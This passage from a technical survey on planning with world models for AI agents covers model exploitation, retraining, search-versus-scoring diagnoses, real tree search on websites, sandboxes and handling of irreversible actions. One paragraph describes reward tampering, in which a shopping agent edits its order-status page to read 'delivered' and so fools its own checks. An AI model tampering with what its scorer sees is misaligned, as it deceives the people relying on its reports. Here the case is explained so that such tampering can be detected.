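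Repairing ReCore's groups of about eight decisions also left an average squared error of 6.3 after 32 further steps, compared with 185.2 after repairing only the largest visible error. But the simulation removed the errors from the selected decisions directly, so it doesn't show that a language model could correct them. ReCore also received an error value for each decision in the artificial graphs, which a real agent would need prediction checks to obtain. Correcting exactly the decisions that Song and Cai had corrupted left no error but lowered ρ by less than ReCore did (1.32 against 1.95), so a larger fall in ρ doesn't necessarily mean a better repair.

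### Retraining on the planner's own mistakes

Penalties and written facts do not change the world model. Retraining can correct it, but only with data on the kinds of plans that search finds, and expert demonstrations contain few of those.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, fit a model, plan with it, run the resulting policy in the real system, add the new transitions to all the earlier data, and fit the model again. If the planner exploits an error in the model, the real outcome enters the training data. They also keep collecting data from an exploration distribution, which should cover the states that a good policy would visit. Without this data, the model might stay wrong about a good route that the planner never takes. The method is "agnostic" because its guarantee holds even if no available model is exactly right, as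 long as one of them fits the collected data well.

Sommer and Schilling's retraining against imagined grasps follows the same logic. In each round, they collected 3,600 episodes with their trained planners and mixed them in equal parts with expert data. They then fine-tuned the world model on the mixture, with a penalty that kept its encoding of images close to the previous one.

The score on the cube task rose from 83.4 to 88.6 with one world model and from 66.6 to 84.8 with the other, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and complete success scores 100. The imagined grasps became much rarer.

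A second round of retraining helped only one of the two models. On the trials that Sommer and Schilling used to choose between rounds, success went from 93.00% to 92.75% with the first model and from 83.25% to 90.33% with the second. They conclude that retraining reduces exploitation without eliminating it, and that when exploitation recurs is still an open question. It can recur because the retrained planner optimizes against a new model, and the old planner's failures cover only the places where the old planner went.

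### Was it the search or the score?

After a failed plan, a prediction check can show that the model was wrong about that plan, but not whether the planner had a better one available. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, investigated this in simulators, where they could also execute plans that the planner had rejected. Their short tasks came from demonstrations, so each had a known solution. The planner was CEM with one of two latent world models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, and it minimized an objective that is mainly the latent distance to the goal image.

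They made three measurements:

- They executed the planner's candidates to see whether any of them would have worked.
- They computed the planner's cost for the known solution. If this was lower than the cost of every recorded candidate, they called the failure a search failure, because the planner would have preferred the solution if it had tried it. Otherwise they called it a scoring failure.
- They computed the same cost from the real final image instead of the predicted one, which shows whether a scoring failure comes from the prediction or from the way the cost measures distance.

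On Push-T, most failures came from the search. Jia and colleagues executed 900 candidates for each of 64 tasks. The planner failed 20 tasks, and in 17 of them the known solution had a lower cost than all 900 candidates. A perfect choice among the candidates would have solved only three of the failed tasks. They found the same pattern with both world models on new Push-T episodes, and with DINO-WM in Wall, a task where an agent must go through a door.

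DINO-WM's planner failed 67 of 112 robot-arm tasks on Meta-World. In each failure, it had evaluated at least one candidate that scored as well as the known solution or better, so the search was not the problem.

To find out why, Jia and colleagues measured how well the cost separated successful plans from failed ones, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 if the cost separates them perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. For example, if two successes have costs of 0.2 and 0.5 and two failures have costs of 0.4 and 0.9, the success has the lower cost in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

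On Meta-World, the AUROC was 0.94 when the cost used the real final images and 0.54 when it used the predicted ones. The distance measure therefore worked, but the predictions made it barely better than chance. The predictions did even worse on pairs of plans for the same task, which are the pairs a planner has to choose between. The cost ordered 98% of these correctly on real outcomes but only 25% on predictions, so a failing plan usually had a lower predicted cost than a successful one. This is what one would expect from model exploitation, because the failing plans included those that CEM had selected for their low predicted cost. The predicted cost averaged 0.32 for CEM's choices and 0.58 for the known solutions, whose real cost was 0.

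This difference between Push-T and Meta-World predicts where a larger search will help. The table shows how many tasks the planner solved when Jia and colleagues quadrupled the size of its search.

| Tasks | World model | Ordinary search | Search four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (96) | DINO-WM | 62 | 70 |
| Push-T (96) | JEPA-WM | 68 | 70 |
| Meta-World (112) | DINO-WM | 45 | 43 |
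| Meta-World (112) | JEPA-WM | 27 | 34 |

The increase from 27 to 34 goes against the prediction, but it could be due to chance. The costs are more informative than the success counts. On Meta-World, the larger search found a plan with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but these reductions were almost uncorrelated with changes in the real cost (−0.10 and −0.02 for the two models). On Push-T, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.24.

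Jia and colleagues also derive how large the exploited error should be. If N plans are about equally good and the errors in their costs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chosen plan will look better than it is by about

σ √(2 ln N)

The formula gives 4.3σ for the 9,000 candidates in an ordinary Push-T search and 4.6σ for 36,000. Most of the damage therefore already occurs at the ordinary size, and quadrupling the search adds little. The formula is only a rough guide because CEM's candidates are not independent.

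If a world model is poor at choosing between action sequences, it may be better to act without it. For each of 168 new Meta-World tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 stretches of demonstration whose start and end positions were closest to those of the task. In 95% of tasks, at least one of the 30 would have worked. Choosing among them with a world model solved 84 tasks with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM, not many more than choosing at random. Executing the average of the 30 action sequences, without any model, solved 127. Averaging cancels some of the random variation between demonstrations, and prediction errors can't affect it because it uses no predictions.

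On Wall, averaging the demonstrations solved 3 of 64 tasks, because the demonstrations pass through the door at different times. Starting CEM from the demonstrations solved 59. On Push-T, averaging solved 44 of 96 tasks, and starting CEM from the demonstrations solved 80 with DINO-WM and 79 with JEPA-WM.

The result on Meta-World also depended on knowing where the robot's hand should end up. Without this information in the retrieval step, averaging solved only 13 of the 168 tasks. Much of averaging's lead over a CEM search that started from the demonstrations came from placing the hand correctly, and its lead in placing the object could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that averaging beats the model's choice among the same 30 demonstrations. With DINO-WM, averaging placed the object correctly in 33 tasks where the model's choice did not, and the reverse happened in 3.

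Something other than prediction error could explain the contrast between these environments, so Jia and colleagues kept Push-T and its planner fixed and made only the world model worse, by storing its predictor with fewer bits. As precision fell, the search failures turned into scoring failures. Starting CEM from demonstrations solved 86 of 96 new episodes with DINO-WM at full precision but only 6 at 4 bits, while averaging, which doesn't use the model, solved 53 at every precision. This is good evidence that the model's errors determine which method works better.

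The diagnosis is less useful in practice because it requires a known solution for every task, which a robot in a new kitchen doesn't have. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that comparing success rates directly would have led to the same choice between averaging and CEM in every setting. But the diagnosis also explains why one works better and shows when a larger search is unlikely to help.

### What an observation can't establish

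A prediction check happens after the action, so, like replanning, it comes too late to prevent mistakes such as a one-click purchase of the wrong kettle. Comparing two models beforehand can prevent some of these mistakes, but this means relying on predictions again.

The check covers only the action the agent took, so a plan that the model underrates may never be tested. This also makes past checks hard to interpret. The optimizer's curse can produce a run of disappointments even if the model doesn't overestimate plans in general. The model can also predict the results of chosen actions correctly and still be wrong about the plans the agent rejected.

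A correct prediction doesn't mean that the outcome is good. If the fault is in the scorer, comparing predictions with what happened won't detect it, and more accurate predictions would only make the agent better at reaching bad outcomes that the scorer rates highly, such as getting the wrong kettle.

Finally, the agent may be able to change what it observes. If the shopping agent can edit the page that displays its order status, it can write "delivered" there. The world model predicts that the page will read "delivered", and it does, so the prediction error is zero. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed such problems as reward tampering, and distinguished between an agent that changes its reward function and one that changes the information the function receives. In both cases, the real score is as misleading as an imagined one. Detecting the tampering requires evidence that the agent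 can't alter, such as whether a kettle has arrived at the door.

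## Trying actions in the real environment instead of imagining them

A prediction check comes too late to prevent a mistake, but this matters much less if the agent can undo its actions. It can try an action, observe and score the real result, then go back and try another, without using a world model. If the agent expects the invented button on page three, it opens the page, finds no button and goes back.

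### Tree search on real web pages

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, built a web agent that searches this way. The agent keeps a frontier, which is a list of pages it has reached but not yet examined, and repeats the following steps:

1. It takes the most promising page from the frontier, returns to it and scores it.
2. If the score is the highest so far, it records the page as the best one found.
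3. If the score passes a threshold, or the agent has examined c pages, it ends the search and goes to the best page.
4. Otherwise, if the page is fewer than d actions deep, it executes b different actions from there and adds the resulting pages to the frontier.

In the main experiments, b was 5, d was 5 and c was 20. A full tree of that size has 3,905 pages below the first one, so the few that the agent examines depend largely on the scorer. The scorer is GPT-4o, which uses screenshots of the path so far to assign one of the same three grades that WebDreamer later adopted. A page's score is the average of 20 grades. A new page keeps its parent's score until the agent examines it, because scoring every page immediately would require the agent to go back more often.

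To return to an earlier page, Koh and colleagues reset the whole site and replay the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position or text that the agent has typed.

Tree search raised the success rate of a GPT-4o agent from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, a related benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. Returning to an earlier step also worked better than starting over. On a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, tree search reached 37.0%, while an agent that made several complete attempts and kept the one with the best score levelled off at about 30%.

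### Real and imagined lookahead on the same tasks

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with this tree search on 233 VisualWebArena tasks, using GPT-4o throughout. The steps and times in the table are averages for the Classifieds site.

| Agent | Success, all sites | Steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6% | 3.4 | 68 |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 4.1 | 184 |
| Tree search with real actions | 26.2% | 9.9 | 749 |

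A second table in the same paper lists WebDreamer at 23.2%, a difference of one task. With either figure, imagined lookahead kept about two thirds of the gain from real search and took about a quarter of the time. The time ratio was similar on the other two sites. Real search solved only six or seven more tasks than WebDreamer, a gap that could be due to chance.

Even if that difference is genuine, it may come from search depth rather than wrong predictions, because WebDreamer looked one step ahead and the tree search could look up to five. Koh and colleagues varied the depth of real search on their 200 tasks, using five branches each time. Success was 24.5% without search, 32.0% at depth one, 35.0% at depth two and 37.0% at depth five. One real step therefore gave 60% of the full gain, roughly the share that WebDreamer got from one imagined step. The task sets differ, so the match is loose,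 but it suggests that relying on GPT-4o's predictions lowered success only slightly at a single step. Real execution may have helped mainly by making further steps useful, whereas WebDreamer's advantage shrank when it imagined a second step.

### What real execution leaves in place

Real execution removes errors in the predicted dynamics, but the agent still has to judge the pages it reaches. If the real basket contains the wrong kettle but the scorer gives the page full marks, the agent stops there. Searching more pages creates more chances for such an error. If the scorer wrongly accepts 2% of unsuccessful pages, independently of one another, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 such pages is 33%.

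Koh and colleagues measured how much the scorer mattered by changing it while keeping the search the same.

| Scorer | Success on 200 tasks |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one grade | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, mean of 5 grades | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, mean of 20 grades | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own success check | 43.5% |

Averaging removed much of the random error in the grades. The remaining gap of 6.5 points probably understates what a better scorer could add, because the benchmark's check gives 0 to every unfinished page and so can't guide the search towards a promising one. The agent still failed 56.5% of the tasks with that check, which recognizes success perfectly, so the search must have failed to reach success in those tasks. The limit of five actions made some tasks impossible.

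Luck can also mislead an agent that tries actions in the real environment. Suppose five plans each work 20% of the time because items on the site go in and out of stock. If the agent tries all five, the chance that at least one works is 67%. But if it then resets the site and replays the plan that worked, the chance of success is again only 20%. The agent has chosen the best of several noisy results, as a planner does with imagined ones. It can avoid this by stopping as soon as a plan works and keeping the result. The problem doesn't arise in Koh and colleagues' formal setting, where the same action in the same state always has the same effect.

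Nor does real execution help if the agent can tamper with what the scorer sees.

### Resets, snapshots and sandboxes

To compare branches fairly, the agent has to start each one from the same state. The simplest way is to reset the environment and replay the earlier actions, but returning to a page five actions deep takes five actions every time. A snapshot saves the complete state, so the agent can restore it directly. Either method needs a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system in which the agent's actions affect nobody else.

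Snapshots are easiest for programming agents, which can work inside a virtual computer. Even there, the agent needs to restore both the files and the running programs. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that if the agent restores only the files, a running program may still hold in memory file contents that no longer exist on disk. If the agent restores only the program, the program works on files that have changed since the snapshot. Either mismatch can make a branch fail for reasons unrelated to the action being tested.

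In a search for code repairs, restoring an earlier state by copying the files and replaying earlier actions took 14.2 seconds per restore. Copying files took only 4% of that time, and the rest went on restarting the agent's software and repeating its actions. DeltaBox restores files and running programs together, and saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. An average step changed 12.2% of the program memory and about 0.005% of the files, so saving only the changes is far less work. A restore took 1.86 milliseconds on average.

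Earlier methods spent 39–51% of the total search time managing the sandbox's state, and DeltaBox cut this to 1–2%. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole search becomes 1.6 to 2 times as fast, a modest gain given that restores are thousands of times faster. Faster restores can also change how an agent searches. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), which proposes a similar system, observes that slow backtracking leads agents to explore fewer alternatives.

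*SPROUT* (2026) avoids saving program memory by not letting the agent leave any process running after its turn. Everything that lasts from one turn to the next is therefore on disk, and the system can start a fresh virtual machine from the saved files. It also restores the agent's record of the conversation to the same point, because otherwise the agent might remember fixing a fault that is present again in the restored files.

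### Purchases, messages and deletions

Most live systems don't let an agent undo its actions this way. When the shopping agent places an order, the shop charges a card and may tell a warehouse to pack the kettle, and cancelling may bring delays and fees. An email is harder to undo, because the recipient may have read it before the agent decides to try a different wording. A backup may hold a copy of a deleted file, but restoring the backup could erase what colleagues have written since.

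Restoring a snapshot of the agent's own computer reverses none of these effects, because they occur outside it. The shop could reset its database, but that would also wipe out other customers' orders. Gu and colleagues could therefore run the tree search on VisualWebArena, whose sites they hosted themselves, but not on their two benchmarks of live websites.

A company could build a sandbox copy of its shop and let the agent search there before it acts on the real one. But the copy is itself a model of the real shop. If it accepts any card number or still lists last week's stock, the agent may choose a plan that works only in the copy. This is also model exploitation, although hand-built copies of software are usually much more accurate than a language model's guesses.

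### Trying only what the agent can undo

An agent can still search a live system if it treats reversible and irreversible actions differently. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) gives a rule for a robot that repairs equipment on the Moon. The robot may take a reversible action unless it knows that a precondition is false. It may take an irreversible action only after verifying every precondition. For example, it can reach for a spare part in its recorded location without first checking that the part is there, because finding the slot empty would waste only seconds, but it must verify that the power is off before removing a module from a unit.

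Under the same rule, the shopping agent could open any product page to see what is there, but could pay only after checking the model, price and address. The rule depends on a correct list of preconditions. If the list omits "the kettle fits a British socket", the agent can check everything on it and still buy the wrong kettle.

Websites don't label which actions are reversible, so a web agent has to guess. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) uses two tests. Before acting, the agent treats most button clicks and presses of the Enter key as potentially destructive, with exceptions for labels such as "search" or "back". After acting, it checks the request the browser sent and counts the action as destructive if the request submitted, changed or deleted data, and harmless if it only fetched data. Only about 37% of the actions flagged beforehand turned out to be destructive under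 the second test. These false alarms do little harm, since the agent only postpones a click. Missing a destructive action is more serious, and both tests could do so if, for instance, a plain link logs the user out through an ordinary fetch request.

The agent tries safe actions first. Once it has taken a destructive one, it discards all earlier pages and restarts the search from where it is. Until then, it can backtrack by opening a second browser tab, loading the nearest page with a stable address and replaying the remaining actions. It compares each page with a stored copy and abandons the attempt if they differ. Using a second tab protects the page in the first, but both tabs normally share the same account, so backtracking couldn't reverse an order if the agent had misclassified placing it as safe.

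Dihan and colleagues tested these parts on 155 WebArena tasks with GPT-4o, adding them one at a time. Each row of the table also includes the parts from the rows above it.

| Version of the agent | Success |
|---|---|
| Several proposed actions, no tree search | 54.84% |
| With simple tree search | 51.61% |
| With handling of destructive actions and jumps to stable pages | 51.61% |
| With a rule for choosing the next action by risk and progress | 58.71% |
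| With replays in a second tab | 60.00% |

Simple tree search solved five fewer tasks than the version without search, so real execution doesn't always help. The complete system solved eight more tasks than the version without search. Most of the improvement came with the selection rule, which favours safe actions early and postpones ones that are destructive or would end the task. Adding the handling of destructive actions left the total unchanged, with four more successes on the forum site and four fewer on the map site. The map site is read-only, so the loss there must come from the new backtracking method or from chance.

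WebOperator completed 54.6% of all 812 WebArena tasks, compared with 19.2% for Koh and colleagues' agent. That difference is weak evidence about the effect of search, because WebOperator's underlying agent was already much stronger.

WebOperator ranks untried actions with a reward model, without imagining the pages they lead to. A world model could draw up the shortlist instead, and the agent could then test the best candidates in the real environment. In the kettle case, an agent that trusts the world model picks plan B, which succeeds 10% of the time, over plan A, which succeeds 60% of the time. If the agent can try B, notice the failure, go back and try A, and the two outcomes are independent, its chance of success rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 64%. The world model then only has to include the best plan in the shortlist, not rank it first. But the agent can't test plan B this way if the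 plan begins with a purchase.

*SCOPE* (2026) combines a model with real trials in household tasks. It checks a plan against symbolic rules about what each action requires and changes, then executes the plan step by step in a simulator. Some plans pass the check but fail in the simulator, for example because an object can't be used as the rules assume. The system uses these failures to correct both the plan and the rules.

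*WebATLAS* (2025) reuses earlier trials instead of making new ones. Its agent looks several steps ahead using stored observations of real pages, so it doesn't depend on a language model to invent the outcomes. This prevents the agent from planning around buttons that never existed, though a stored page may be out of date and show a button that the site has since removed.
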